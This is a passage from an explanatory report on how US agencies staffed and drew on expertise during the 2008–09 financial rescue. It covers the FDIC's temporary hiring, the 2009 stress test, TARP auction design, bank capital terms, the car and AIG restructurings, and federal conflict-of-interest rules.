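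Adam Storch's appointment drew more attention. On 16 October 2009 the SEC (2009) named him managing executive of its enforcement division, a new post equivalent to chief operating officer. He was 29 and came from Goldman's Business Intelligence Group, according to CBS News' *Goldman Exec Named COO of SEC Enforcement*. In *SEC Hires First COO for Enforcement* (2009), a blog for securities lawyers wrote that the news "Bolsters Goldman Sachs Conspiracy Theory".

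Storch's duties covered budgets, information technology, administration and the distribution of money to harmed investors. Most of this work had little to do with deciding which firms to investigate, or with the knowledge of markets that the SEC said it needed after Madoff, so both the agency's critics and its supporters may have read too much into his last employer. He had one more sensitive duty, which was to supervise the Office of Market Intelligence with the division's deputy director. That office handles tips and complaints, so its decisions about which ones to pass on can affect which cases the division pursues.

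In April 2010, six months after Storch arrived, the SEC sued Goldman over a mortgage investment. His appointment evidently did not protect the bank from that case, though one lawsuit does not show how the division handled every tip. Storch stayed almost five years, until July 2014, far longer than Paulson's advisers, who had only a few months. When he left, the SEC (2014) credited him with a key role in the most significant restructuring in the division's history, including the creation of specialised units and a whistleblower office, though farewell announcements are usually generous.

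### Temporary staff for failed banks

The FDIC needed large numbers of people more than it needed rare skills. When a bank fails, the FDIC tries to find another bank to buy some or all of it. It then manages and sells whatever is left and pays the creditors, a process called receivership. Nearly 500 banks failed between 2008 and 2013, and the division that handled the failures had 227 employees in 2008.

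The division was small partly by choice. *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter of the FDIC's own history of the crisis, explains that the agency had hired permanent staff for the bank failures of the 1980s. Getting rid of them afterwards was slow, disruptive and bad for morale, and senior officials resolved not to hire permanent staff for temporary work again. They let the workforce shrink while failures were rare. They knew the agency might at first be short of people if many banks failed at once, but thought this unlikely. They also rehearsed the failure of large banks and trained employees in several kinds of work so that staff could be reassigned.

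When the 2008 crisis began, the FDIC did not at first have enough examiners to get to troubled banks promptly. Arleas Upton Kea, its director of administration, organised the hiring. Partnership for Public Service's *You can bank on it*, an admiring case study from a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, describes her methods. Kea worked with the Office of Personnel Management to hire more people directly and to make several offers from one job notice. For some posts the FDIC asked only for a résumé. It brought back retired employees and opened temporary offices in Irvine, Jacksonville and Chicago, each of which hired hundreds of people in six months.

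The FDIC's division for failed banks grew to more than 2,100 people by 2010. By 2011, 80 percent of them were on term appointments, which end on a set date. The FDIC hired nearly 500 more term employees to help examine banks that were still open. The agency's total workforce was about 6,560 in the winter of 2009–10 and about 7,400 later in 2010, according to reports from the FDIC Office of Inspector General. The number of receiverships rose from 187 to 265 in the first half of 2010.

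Many of the term employees, whether new or returning, already knew the work because they had been regulators or liquidators in earlier downturns. In effect, people trained in the previous crisis served as a reserve for this one. The Treasury had no such reserve because there had been no earlier TARP. The case study also mentions recruits from the private sector but gives no number.

The term appointments made it easier for the FDIC to shrink again. For 2011 it authorised 9,252 posts, just over 2,300 of them in the failed-bank division, according to American Banker's *FDIC Aims to Stay Focused as It Moves Beyond Crisis*. By the 2013 budget the total had fallen to 8,026 and the division to 1,463, and American Banker's *FDIC Budget Slowly Returning to Pre-Crisis Levels* says that the latest cuts fell almost entirely on non-permanent posts. National Mortgage News' *FDIC Plans to Close Irvine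 Office* reported that roughly 490 temporary employees at that office would lose their jobs by January 2012.

Temporary hiring can also raise doubts about fairness. In 2015 the FDIC Office of Inspector General received three complaints about hiring in the failed-bank division, which led to its evaluation *FDIC's Process for Filling Certain DRR Time-Limited Positions* (2017). The hiring rush was long over by 2015, so the complaints are weak evidence about the hiring of 2009.

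### The 2009 stress test

The regulators used their existing staff for the most important piece of analysis in the rescue, the stress test of the large banks. In early 2009 investors did not trust these banks to survive a deep recession. Ross, Rhee and Metrick (2015) explain in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C* that the new administration wanted to convince the public the banks had enough capital even for a very bad outcome. The Treasury announced the test but generally left the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC to design and run it.

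The test covered the 19 American bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. It ran from 25 February to late April. The Federal Reserve's paper on the method, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), says more than 150 senior supervisors, on-site examiners, analysts and economists from the agencies took part. That was about eight people for each bank, and more than the 113 who worked at OFS in mid-March. The paper mentions no outside recruits, but it also doesn't give the staff's earlier careers.

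Economists and supervisors first wrote two scenarios. The baseline was the average of private forecasts, and the "more adverse" scenario was a longer and deeper recession.

| | 2009 baseline | 2009 more adverse | 2010 baseline | 2010 more adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | −3.3% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 8.4% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −22% | −4% | −7% |

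The Fed used the accuracy of past forecasts to estimate a roughly 10 percent chance that unemployment would reach the adverse figure for 2010. Some academics and investors complained that the scenario was too mild. The 2009 unemployment average of 9.3 percent supported their complaint, but the 2010 average of 9.6 percent was below the adverse figure.

The supervisors then gave the banks a range of likely loss rates for each of 12 types of loan. In the adverse scenario, for example, the two-year ranges were 7 to 8.5 percent for first mortgages and 18 to 20 percent for credit card loans. Each bank used these ranges to project its own losses and income, and needed strong evidence to go below them. Five firms with large trading businesses also had to estimate their losses if the market movements of the second half of 2008 happened again all at once.

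The banks had an interest in low estimates of their losses, so the supervisors checked them. Each team compared all 19 banks on one subject, such as mortgages or commercial loans. The mortgage team used details such as borrowers' credit scores and the size of each loan relative to the value of the house. Other staff examined more than 100,000 securities. When the supervisors' estimate of a bank's income was lower than the bank's, the supervisors used their own figure.

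The agencies also argued among themselves. In April a change in accounting rules allowed banks to recognise smaller losses on some securities, and some staff wanted to apply it throughout. The regulators applied it only in the baseline scenario. The Fed had set up a voting system for such disputes, but GAO found that the agencies usually agreed without using it.

The last step turned losses into a capital requirement. At the end of 2010, after two years of the adverse scenario, each bank had to have core capital of at least 6 percent of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. At least 4 percent had to be common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. In simplified form, the calculation for common equity was:

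*projected equity = starting equity + after-tax (income − losses − additions to reserves) − preferred dividends*

*shortfall = 4% of risk-weighted assets − projected equity*

KeyCorp, a regional bank based in Ohio, began with $6.0 billion of common equity. The supervisors projected $6.7 billion of losses and, after additions to reserves, $2.1 billion of income to absorb them. Before tax and dividends, its equity would fall by $4.6 billion to $1.4 billion, roughly $2.9 billion short of 4 percent of its risk-weighted assets, which was about $4.3 billion. The supervisors' full calculation, which included tax, preferred dividends and assets due to come onto the balance sheet, gave a gap of $2.5 billion. KeyCorp's first-quarter results and steps it had taken since December reduced this to $1.8 billion.

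Projected losses for all 19 firms came to $599.2 billion. The projected loss rate on loans was 9.1 percent over two years, higher than American commercial banks had suffered even in the 1930s. The Fed published the results on 7 May under the same main title, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). Ten firms were short of common equity by a total of $185 billion, measured at the end of 2008. Asset sales, share exchanges and first-quarter earnings cut the total to $74.6 billion. Citigroup accounted for $87.1 billion of the reduction, partly by offering common shares in exchange for preferred ones. Such an exchange gives a bank more of the capital that absorbs losses first but does not bring in new money.

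Investors then provided new money. Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley together raised more than $16 billion the day after the results came out. Nine of the ten firms met their targets without new government capital. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, received $3.8 billion from TARP's car industry programme. The Treasury closed the fund it had set up for the stress test without investing anything from it.

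In its 2010 study, GAO reported that bank officials, regulators and credit rating agencies thought publishing the stress test results had strengthened confidence. Many of them had taken part in the test and had reason to think well of it. The Fed was also buying huge amounts of mortgage securities in spring 2009, and GAO had warned that June that it was hard to attribute any improvement to TARP in particular because so many measures were under way. The test's effect on bank capital is much clearer than its effect on confidence.

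GAO also compared half of the two-year loss estimates with actual losses in 2009. The 19 firms lost 1.9 percent on first mortgages, below the estimated 3.5 to 4.25 percent, and 10.1 percent on credit card loans, slightly above the estimated range. GMAC did much worse, with one-year losses in several categories that exceeded the full two-year estimates.

### When the regulators needed outsiders

The stress test suited the agencies' own staff because much of it resembled their usual work. They knew how loans go bad, they could demand data from the banks, and they had colleagues on site who knew each firm. A newly hired banker might well have come from one of the 19 firms being tested, and would have needed time to learn how to compare them.

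But these agencies had also supervised the same banks before the crisis. Regulators and bank officials told GAO that the banks' earlier stress tests had not covered their whole portfolios, and in 2010 the Fed still had no criteria for judging how rigorous a bank's assumptions were. By 2009, the examiners' superiors had given them a common question and a deadline, and let them publish the answers. The examiners themselves had probably not become much more skilled since 2007. Hiring will not solve the problem at an agency that has the right staff but has not asked them the right question.

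The supervisors did use outside expertise in the test, in the form of software and data. They used commercial models to estimate losses on property loans, and outside firms' measures of how likely companies were to default. They relied more on the banks to estimate what a firm would lose if its trading partners failed. The banks made these calculations themselves, the quality varied, and the supervisors produced their own estimates only in some cases. Someone with Alix's experience could have helped most here, though it is unclear from the published accounts whether he took part.

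The Treasury's problem, by contrast, was poor access to supervisors' information, which hiring from Wall Street could not have fixed. It owned $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 firms, but GAO found in June 2009 that the Fed had no arrangement for keeping OFS informed about their condition. OFS could hire people who knew how to value a bank, but the supervisors had the best information about these banks.

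## Matching expertise to the task: asset auctions, bank capital and company restructurings

The Treasury needed different knowledge for each part of the rescue. Academic economists did good work helping to design auctions for mortgage securities, but the Treasury abandoned the plan. Former bankers wrote the terms on which the Treasury invested in banks, which quickly drew in hundreds of banks but gave them a large subsidy. Restructuring specialists reorganised two car companies and AIG into companies that could survive. Taxpayers lost money on the car companies and made money on AIG, but skill explains only part of either result.

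### An auction for securities that nobody traded

Swagel insists that Paulson really intended to buy mortgage assets when he asked Congress for $700 billion. The Treasury therefore had to price securities that had almost stopped trading, and its staff turned to reverse auctions, in which many sellers compete to sell to one buyer and the price falls as they bid. The Congressional Research Service's *Auction Basics* notes that the government had used reverse auctions since the Revolutionary War, but warns that a buyer who encourages more competition may overpay for poor assets.

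In September 2008, two auction specialists at the University of Maryland explained the danger in *Auction Design Critical for Rescue Plan* (Ausubel and Cramton, 2008). They began with the simplest possible auction. The Treasury announces the total amount it wants to buy across all kinds of mortgage securities. The auctioneer starts at nearly 100 cents per dollar of face value, and almost every bank offers to sell. The auctioneer then lowers the price in steps, and at each step the banks state how much they would still sell. When the amount offered falls to the amount the Treasury wants, the auction stops and every remaining seller gets the same price.

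Suppose the owners of five securities know that they are worth 5, 15, 25, 45 and 70 cents. The Treasury cannot tell the securities apart and wants to buy three. As the auction price falls, the owner of the 70-cent security drops out first, and the owner of the 45-cent security drops out at about 45 cents. With three sellers left, the Treasury pays about 45 cents each for securities worth an average of 15 cents. The buyer gets the worst assets because the sellers know more about what they are worth, a problem economists call adverse selection.

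The Maryland economists' own example had values spread evenly from zero to 75 cents. If the auction ends at 30 cents, the Treasury buys everything worth less than that, which is worth 15 cents on average. The same holds at any other price *p* up to 75 cents:

*average value of the securities bought = p ÷ 2*

The Treasury would always pay twice the value of what it bought. It would also reward the banks that had made the worst investments, and its money would remove fewer bad assets from the system.

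In October, *A Troubled Asset Reverse Auction* (Ausubel and Cramton, 2008) proposed a two-part remedy. The Treasury would first hold a separate auction for each widely owned security and buy no more than about half of it. Owners of the same security would then compete to sell, and the price would settle near what the median owner thought it was worth. Owners who did not sell would also benefit from having a credible price for what they still held.

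This works only if no owner is too large. A bank that owned all of a security could offer exactly half of it at the opening price, which would end the auction at once, however worthless the security was. The economists therefore borrowed a rule from an American electricity market, under which the Treasury would never buy more than the total offered by everyone except the three largest sellers:

*amount to buy = the smaller of (50% of the security's face value) and (total offered − offers of the three largest sellers)*

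For example, if the owners of a security with a face value of $1 billion offered $800 million of it, and the three largest accounted for $450 million of that, the Treasury would buy the remaining $350 million. If three banks owned the whole issue, the Treasury would buy nothing.

For securities with only a few owners, the Treasury would later auction many securities together, using reference prices. A reference price is the buyer's estimate of what a security is worth, and banks bid a percentage of it instead of cents on the dollar. If the reference prices are correctly set at 60 cents for one security and 20 cents for another, a bank that would accept 57 cents for the first and a bank that would accept 19 cents for the second both bid 95 percent, so they compete on equal terms.

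But suppose the Treasury mistakenly sets the reference prices at 50 and 30 cents. The owner of the better security now has to bid 114 percent to get 57 cents. The owner of the worse one can bid 90 percent, win, and collect 27 cents for something worth 20. Errors in the reference prices bring back adverse selection. Ausubel and Cramton thought the Treasury was unlikely to have accurate reference prices at first, since there were so few trades to base them on. They wanted to hold the single-security auctions first and use the results to estimate prices for everything else.

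They published this design two days after the rescue law passed and thought the first auctions could start within weeks. They also made a political argument for auctions. The Treasury's main alternative was to have professional asset managers negotiate purchases, and the public would reasonably suspect favouritism. Fixed rules would leave officials and advisers much less room to favour anyone, wherever those officials and advisers had worked before.

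### Testing the auctions on students

The Maryland group tested its ideas while the Treasury was still working on the plan. *Common-Value Auctions with Liquidity Needs* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2009) describes twelve sessions in October and November 2008. PhD students played the banks and could earn about $1,200 each. In the main experiment they sold eight securities. The true value of each security was the average of eight random numbers between 0 and 100, and each bidder saw only one of those numbers. Like a real bank, a bidder therefore had only partial information about a security's value.

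The researchers compared a descending "clock" auction like the one described above with a sealed-bid auction, in which bidders submit all their offers at once. The Treasury paid about the same in both. The student bankers did better with the clock, because they could watch prices change and decide which securities to sell to raise the cash they needed. They also made fewer mistakes. The researchers adapted commercial software for the job in one week and trained the bidders in three hours.

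In these tests the Treasury paid less than the securities were worth, but that result depended heavily on how the researchers modelled the banks' need for cash. In most sessions, bidders received a bonus of one dollar for every dollar of sales, up to a limit, so a bidder below the limit could profit from selling a security for just over half its value. Real banks needed cash in October 2008, but nobody knew whether they needed it that badly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which auction format works best than about what taxpayers would have paid.

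*Endogenous reference price auctions for a diverse set of commodities* (Armantier and Holt, 2023) reports that the Treasury considered several auction formats and settled on one that used reference prices. Armantier, Holt and Charles Plott worked on the Treasury's design team in 2008 and kept testing the design after the government shelved it. Their 2013 paper, *A Procurement Auction for Toxic Assets with Asymmetric Information*, concluded that the design could avoid serious adverse selection and manipulation by bidders "even with inaccurate reference prices".

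Armantier and Holt later gave a less encouraging summary of the same experiments. They wrote that the auction performed well when the buyer knew the true values, but could perform substantially worse when the buyer had to rely on rough estimates. Both statements can be true, since an auction can beat the crude alternatives and still do much worse with bad information, which is what the Treasury would have had. In their 2023 paper, the two economists tested a simple improvement in an auction where the organiser was selling, not buying. They set each reference price halfway between the organiser's first estimate and the middle bid, so that the bids corrected some of the errors in the estimate. The organiser's profit rose, but the idea came too late for TARP.

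### Why the Treasury cancelled the auctions

On Sunday 26 October 2008, the Treasury's auction team came back from a day of meetings in New York believing the purchases could go ahead, but Paulson cancelled the auctions that evening. According to Swagel, they were essentially ready, including a method for setting prices, and the team had planned to try both a sealed-bid and a clock version.

The main reason was that TARP might not have enough money both to buy assets and to meet the banks' need for capital. Officials thought they would have to spend at least $200 billion on assets to make a difference. They had already set aside $250 billion of the $700 billion for bank shares, and they expected AIG to need some as well. The New York Fed estimated that banks might need up to $100 billion more capital in a moderate recession, and perhaps another $250 billion in a severe one. After the bank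 shares, $200 billion of asset purchases and the $40 billion that went to AIG in November, TARP would have had $210 billion left to cover a possible need of $350 billion.

The auctions would also have been slow. The Treasury might have held the first in early December and bought a few hundred million dollars' worth of securities while the staff got used to the system. After that it expected to buy $5 billion to $10 billion a month. Spending $200 billion at that rate would have taken 20 to 40 months, and the banks were already in trouble.

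Congress had also made the economists' work harder. The law required banks that sold assets to give the government warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares later at a fixed price. Suppose two banks each own an identical security worth $10, but the first bank's warrants are worth $2 and the second's are worth 50 cents. The first bank would ask $12 for the security and warrants together, and the second would ask $10.50. The auction would treat the second bank as the cheaper seller, although the securities are the same. Swagel says the team thought of ways around this but concluded that these workarounds would defeat the intention of Congress. Limits on executive pay, which applied once a firm had sold more than a certain amount, required another tracking system.

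The Treasury used its ordinary contracting process to choose a firm to run the auctions, and the firm's staff did not seem to understand why the auction format mattered. Swagel admits that the firm was getting mixed signals from inside the Treasury. Some officials feared that low auction prices would make other banks look insolvent, and some of them thought the auction plan resembled "a big science project".

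The professors were not to blame for the failure, because they had answered the question the Treasury asked. Ausubel and Cramton said that they took the law as given. They had less to offer on whether buying assets was the best use of $700 billion. That question needed an official who knew banking, the budget and Congress, and the answer changed during October. The auction specialists spent several weeks on work the government never used, but this did much less harm than buying $200 billion of the wrong assets would have done.

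### Economists outside the Treasury and the case for capital

Other economists were arguing publicly that the Treasury should not buy the assets at all. Many of the best-known critics taught at the University of Chicago's business school. They argued that buying the assets at a fair price does nothing for a bank with too little capital.

Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $4 of capital. If the Treasury buys $10 of its mortgage securities for what they are worth, the bank has $10 more cash and $10 less in securities, and its capital is still $4. The bank becomes safer only if the Treasury pays too much. If the Treasury instead spends less than half as much, $4, on new shares, the bank's capital doubles to $8 and it can survive twice the losses.

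Swagel answered the critics on an economics blog in September 2008 and later repeated his reply. He argued that announcing a large buyer could raise the price of the securities, so the Treasury might strengthen the banks without paying more than the new market price. But the critics' arithmetic fitted October better, when the banks faced large losses and the Treasury had limited money. Paulson came to favour putting capital into the banks for this reason.

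Swagel's stronger reply was that House Republicans would have given no votes to a bill that looked like nationalising the banks, and that Democrats would not have passed it alone. He was similarly impatient with Luigi Zingales of Chicago, who proposed to make banks' lenders swap their loans for shares. This would have given the banks a large cushion against losses at no cost to taxpayers, but it required a rapid change in bankruptcy law, and Congress had taken years to pass the previous one. Swagel suggests that academics who write that the government should "force" banks to do something should name the law that permits it.

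The economists influenced the rescue most through this public argument, while they held no office and advised nobody. Swagel grants that their calls for capital made the switch easier to defend. A government can benefit from outside experts without hiring them if it listens to critics who have no stake in its current plan.

### Goldman's two investors

Paulson's deal team, which included Jester, had been working on a plan for the government to invest alongside private investors on equal terms, but by early October few private investors were willing. Between Thursday 9 October and Monday 13 October, the team, bank regulators and outside lawyers wrote terms for the government to invest alone.

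The preferred shares paid a dividend of 5 percent a year for five years. The rate then rose to 9 percent to encourage the banks to buy the shares back. Each bank also gave the Treasury ten-year warrants to buy ordinary shares worth 15 percent of the investment, at the average share price of the previous 20 days. The warrants let taxpayers share in the gain if the bank recovered. Banks could keep paying dividends to their shareholders but could not raise them.

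Goldman Sachs is an unusually good case for comparison, because the investor Warren Buffett had agreed to buy similar securities from it three weeks earlier. The president of the United Steelworkers, Ron Bloom's union, made the comparison in an angry letter to Paulson, as The Nation's *Paulson's Swindle Revealed* reported.

| | Buffett's company, September 2008 | Treasury, October 2008 |
|---|---|---|
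| Investment | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Annual dividend | 10% | 5%, rising to 9% after five years |
| Shares covered by warrants | $5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Price per share | $115 | $122.90 |
| Life of warrants | 5 years | 10 years |
| Premium if Goldman bought back the preferred shares | 10% | none |

Per dollar invested, Buffett got twice the Treasury's initial dividend and more than six times as many warrants. Each $100 of the Treasury's shares paid $5 a year for five years and $9 a year after that. If investors wanted a 10 percent return on Goldman's preferred shares, the first five payments would have a present value of about $19 and the later ones about $56, for a total of about $75. The Treasury had paid $100 for the shares and its warrants.

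Goldman repaid the $10 billion in June 2009. By then the Treasury had received $318 million in dividends. In July Goldman paid another $1.1 billion to cancel the warrants, so the government made about $1.4 billion in nine months.

On Buffett's terms, $10 billion would have earned about $640 million in dividends over the same period, a $1 billion premium on repayment, and the right to buy 87 million shares at $115. At that July's share price of around $160, using the right would have yielded a profit of $3.9 billion. The total is about $5.5 billion, almost four times what the Treasury made. Most of the difference comes from the rise in Goldman's share price, which nobody could count on in October 2008.

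But Buffett had picked one firm that badly wanted his money and his reputation, whereas the Treasury needed nine banks to accept on the same afternoon and thousands more to consider applying. Swagel points out that the Treasury had no legal power to make a healthy bank take the money, so it had to make an offer that banks would be unwise to refuse.

### What the uniform terms cost

The Congressional Oversight Panel hired its own outside experts to find out whether taxpayers had got a fair deal. Two finance professors and a former New York City official designed the study, and the valuation firm Duff & Phelps carried it out. They used only public information to estimate what investors would have paid for the Treasury's securities just after each deal became public. The table gives some of the results from the panel's *Valuing Treasury’s Acquisitions* (2009).

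| Company | Treasury paid (billions) | Estimated value (billions) | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bancorp | $6.6 | $6.3 | 5% |
| Wells Fargo | $25.0 | $23.2 | 7% |
| JPMorgan Chase | $25.0 | $20.6 | 18% |
| Goldman Sachs | $10.0 | $7.5 | 25% |
| Citigroup, first investment | $25.0 | $15.5 | 38% |
| Morgan Stanley | $10.0 | $5.8 | 42% |
| Citigroup, second investment | $20.0 | $10.0 | 50% |
| AIG | $40.0 | $14.8 | 63% |

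Across the ten largest deals, the Treasury received securities worth about $66 for every $100 it spent. The panel extended the results to all the Treasury's purchases in 2008 and calculated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for assets worth $176 billion. Paulson had told the public that the money was "an investment, not an expenditure", and in December the Treasury had said that the preferred stock was worth about what it had paid. The panel's figures contradict that December statement, at least if value means what a private buyer would have paid.

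In the main programme, weaker banks received larger subsidies. Every bank paid the same 5 percent, which was close to the market rate for U.S. Bancorp but far below the market rate for Morgan Stanley. The panel blamed the size of the shortfall on the Treasury's decision not to charge each bank according to its risk, as an ordinary investor would have done.

But the Treasury had good reason to offer every bank the same terms. If it had offered U.S. Bancorp money at 6 percent and Morgan Stanley at 15, anyone who read the announcement would have learned which bank the government thought was in danger, and lenders might have pulled their money from that bank the next morning. If the Treasury had offered help only to weak banks, accepting it would have sent the same signal, and banks would have put off applying until it was too late. This fear of being marked as weak is called stigma. Because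 strong and weak banks received the same terms together, taking the money did not reveal which banks were weak. Uniform terms also saved time, since nobody had to negotiate with each bank. By late January 2009, 317 institutions had received $194 billion.

The designers therefore knew they were giving up some return, and they got something of value in exchange. Swagel recalls, however, that most of the nine chief executives needed little persuading, which suggests that the Treasury could have asked for somewhat more, such as larger warrants. These would have cost the banks no cash during the panic, and every bank could still have received the same terms. The Congressional Oversight Panel did not decide whether the subsidy was justified, and members acknowledged when they released the report that the Treasury might have had valid policy reasons for it.

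The Chicago economists Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales compared how much the whole package of 13 and 14 October helped the banks with how much it cost taxpayers. In the December 2008 version of *Paulson's Gift*, Veronesi and Zingales (2008) estimated that the package had raised the value of the banks' shares and debts by $109 billion, at a cost to taxpayers of $112 billion to $135 billion. On those figures, it had created no value in the banking sector. In the version a year later, Veronesi and Zingales (2009) put the increase at $130 billion and the cost at only $21 billion to $44 billion, for a net gain of $86 billion to $109 billion. They attributed the gain to a lower risk of bankruptcy, and thought that bankruptcy would destroy 22 percent of a bank's value.

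Within a year, the same researchers had gone from judging the programme a waste of money to judging it a large success, so neither estimate should carry too much weight. Both depend on how markets moved over a few days when governments around the world were announcing rescues. The researchers tried to allow for this by taking the change in the cost of insuring banks' debts against default and subtracting the change for General Electric's finance arm, a large firm outside the programme.

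The study's findings on who gained are probably more reliable. According to *Paulson's Gift*, Chicago Booth's summary of the study, bondholders of the ten participating banks gained $120.5 billion, while shareholders as a group lost $2.8 billion. Shareholders of Goldman and Citigroup gained about $8 billion each, and those of JPMorgan lost $34 billion. JPMorgan's loss fits with giving every bank the same terms, since a strong bank loses some of its advantage when the government props up its rivals.

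Much of the benefit also had little to do with the deal team's terms. Swagel notes that most of the "gift" in this research came from the FDIC's guarantee of new bank debt, announced at the same time. A common measure of distrust between banks is the gap between what they charge each other for one-month loans and the expected overnight rate. It fell from nearly 3.5 percentage points to about 1 after the announcements, but nobody knows how far it would have fallen with the guarantee alone.

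The bank share programme eventually returned more than the Treasury had put in, but this does not refute the panel's valuation. Someone who pays $100 for a risky claim worth $78 may still make money if things turn out well, and the banks did recover, helped by very low interest rates, the debt guarantee and the stress test. The former bankers deserve credit for terms that banks accepted within hours and that gave the Treasury some share of the recovery, but not for the recovery itself.

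### Forty days in bankruptcy

The government used little restructuring expertise when it first aided the car industry. By early February 2009 the Treasury had lent about $24 billion to General Motors, Chrysler and their finance companies. Swagel calls the decision "straightforwardly political" because Congress did not want to provide the money and President Bush did not want his term to end with the companies' bankruptcies. The loans gave the next administration time to act, but in Swagel's view lending to companies that cannot survive as they are wastes public money while everyone looks for an agreement.

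Rattner's team changed the approach. On 30 March 2009 the administration rejected GM's and Chrysler's plans as inadequate and pushed out GM's chief executive. It gave Chrysler 30 days to agree on an alliance with the Italian carmaker Fiat, and GM 60 days to write a tougher plan. Both companies later filed for bankruptcy.

The specialists' main contribution was to use a sale under section 363 of the bankruptcy code, in which the court lets a company sell its useful assets quickly to a new owner, free of most old debts. The unwanted factories and unpaid claims stay with the old company. An ordinary reorganisation, in which creditors vote on a plan for the whole company, can take years, and many people doubted that customers would buy cars from a bankrupt manufacturer for that long. Chrysler's sale closed 41 days after the company filed for bankruptcy, and GM's closed after 39.

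The team also decided, in effect, who would own the new companies. The Treasury converted most of its loans to GM into 61 percent of the new company's shares. A health fund for retired workers received 17.5 percent, and the old bondholders received 10 percent plus warrants. At Chrysler, senior lenders recovered about 29 cents on the dollar, while the retirees' fund, whose claim ranked behind theirs, got a majority of the shares. Critics saw this as a favour to the union. The administration replied that a car company needs its workers more than its old lenders, and that the lenders would have recovered even less in a liquidation.

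The Treasury put $79.7 billion into the auto industry and got back about $70.4 billion. It lost the most on GM, more than $10 billion, and made a profit on GMAC, later called Ally. Americans bought 10.4 million new cars and light trucks in 2009 and more than 15 million in 2013, when the Treasury sold its last GM shares. Without this recovery in sales, the Treasury would have lost much more, however good the restructuring was.

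No private lender would finance a bankruptcy of GM's size that summer, so the team's legal skill would have been useless without public money. But the money alone had not repaired the companies over the winter. The best evidence that the specialists added something is the change between December and July. The government was lending to the same two companies in the same recession, but its loans only achieved a delay at first, and by July both companies had much lower debts. The dollar value of that difference is hard to estimate without knowing how many jobs and how much tax revenue would have been lost in a liquidation.

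The team knew more about finance than about selling cars. It pressed both companies, especially GM, to speed up their planned dealership closures, and together they moved to drop more than 2,000 dealerships. In 2010 TARP's special inspector general criticised this advice, finding that the team had not adequately considered the job losses and that experts disagreed about whether rapid closures would save much. A specialist in company debts was the right person to plan the bankruptcy, but the Treasury also needed someone who knew the car business to advise on the dealerships.

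### Millstein and AIG

AIG looked like the worst investment in TARP. The Congressional Oversight Panel had valued the Treasury's first $40 billion investment in the insurer at less than $15 billion, and Swagel (2009) called the company a "black hole for taxpayer money". By early 2010 AIG had used all of the first $40 billion and drawn $5.3 billion of a further $29.8 billion (Congressional Oversight Panel, 2010).

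Jim Millstein joined the Treasury in 2009 as its chief restructuring officer. He had been a bankruptcy lawyer and then a restructuring banker at Lazard. By the time he arrived, the rescuers had paid AIG's trading partners in full, so he could work only on the rest of the rescue. AIG owed money to the New York Fed, the Treasury held preferred shares, and a trust held most of the voting rights for the taxpayer. With so many government claims ahead of them, private investors had little reason to put money into the company.

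The plan that Millstein helped negotiate, announced in September 2010, dealt with these claims in order. AIG would sell its two big foreign life insurance businesses and use the proceeds to repay the New York Fed. One raised about $20 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange that October, and the insurer MetLife bought the other for about $16 billion. The Treasury would then swap its $49 billion of preferred shares for ordinary shares. Those shares and the trust's stake gave the Treasury 92 percent of AIG when the deal closed in January 2011.

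The swap was a gamble because the Treasury gave up preferred shares, which have first claim on what a company can pay its shareholders, for shares that might be worth more or less. It needed an average price of about $28.73 a share to recover its money. It sold the shares in stages, the first in May 2011 at $29 and the last in December 2012 at $32.50. By the Treasury's count, the Federal Reserve had earned $17.7 billion and the Treasury $5 billion, a total of $22.7 billion on a combined commitment of $182 billion.

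Millstein's plan made it possible to sell the shares because investors could now see what they were buying. But the Treasury's profit depended on the New York Fed's decision in September 2008, long before he arrived, to demand nearly 80 percent of AIG's equity in return for its emergency loan. The shares from this stake cost TARP nothing and raised about $17.6 billion. Without them, the Treasury would have lost more than $12 billion. The Fed's profit came from interest and from the mortgage securities it had taken over, which it could hold until their prices recovered. A private owner with the same advisers would probably have had to sell them earlier.

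### The final bill

TARP's last programmes closed in 2023. GAO put TARP's lifetime cost at $31.1 billion, on $443.5 billion paid out. The main results below include the government's borrowing costs, so the loss on the car industry is larger than the difference between money paid out and money returned.

| Part of TARP | Paid out | Lifetime result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank shares under the CPP | $205 billion | gain of about $16 billion |
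| Car industry | $80 billion | loss of about $12 billion |
| AIG, without the extra shares | $68 billion | loss of about $15 billion |
| Help for homeowners | $31 billion | cost of about $31 billion |

Smaller programmes, including the extra support for Citigroup and Bank of America, earned most of the rest. Together, the investments roughly broke even, which almost nobody expected when the panel published its valuation in February 2009. The net cost roughly equals what the Treasury spent on preventing foreclosures, which it paid out as subsidies and never expected to get back.

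## Conflicts of interest in individual appointments

The people who negotiated with banks and AIG for the government could have profited if they owned shares affected by the deals. Federal law requires government employees in this position to sell the shares, stay out of the decision, or get written permission to take part. These rules worked best when officials applied them before someone started work. In September 2008, Paulson and a senior New York Fed official got permission only after the government had rescued AIG. The law did not cover the Treasury's main representative at AIG.

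### How an ethics officer checks a recruit

The main rule is a criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, which forbids government employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter when they know that they have a financial interest in it. Giving advice counts as taking part, even if someone else makes the final decision. The law also covers the financial interests of certain others, including an employee's spouse, minor children, and any organisation with which the employee is negotiating for a job or has already arranged one. A banker who has agreed to return to a bank after six months in government therefore has the same kind of conflict as one who owns its shares, though merely hoping to return does not create a conflict under this law.

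Section 208 covers ordinary employees and, since 1977, the directors and staff of the Federal Reserve banks. It also covers special government employees, temporary officials whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. Some other rules are lighter for them. For example, a private employer may pay them for their time in government, which would be a crime for an ordinary salaried official. The law does not mention contractors.

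An ethics officer starts by comparing the holdings on the recruit's financial disclosure form with the duties of the job, looking for decisions that would have a direct and predictable effect on the recruit's finances. A decision about one bank in which the recruit has invested is easy to spot, but a decision about a whole group of banks can also count. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees the conflict-of-interest rules, issued a guide in February 2008 for officers reviewing nominees to Senate-confirmed posts. It told them to finish this comparison before drafting an ethics agreement, in which the nominee promises to take particular steps.

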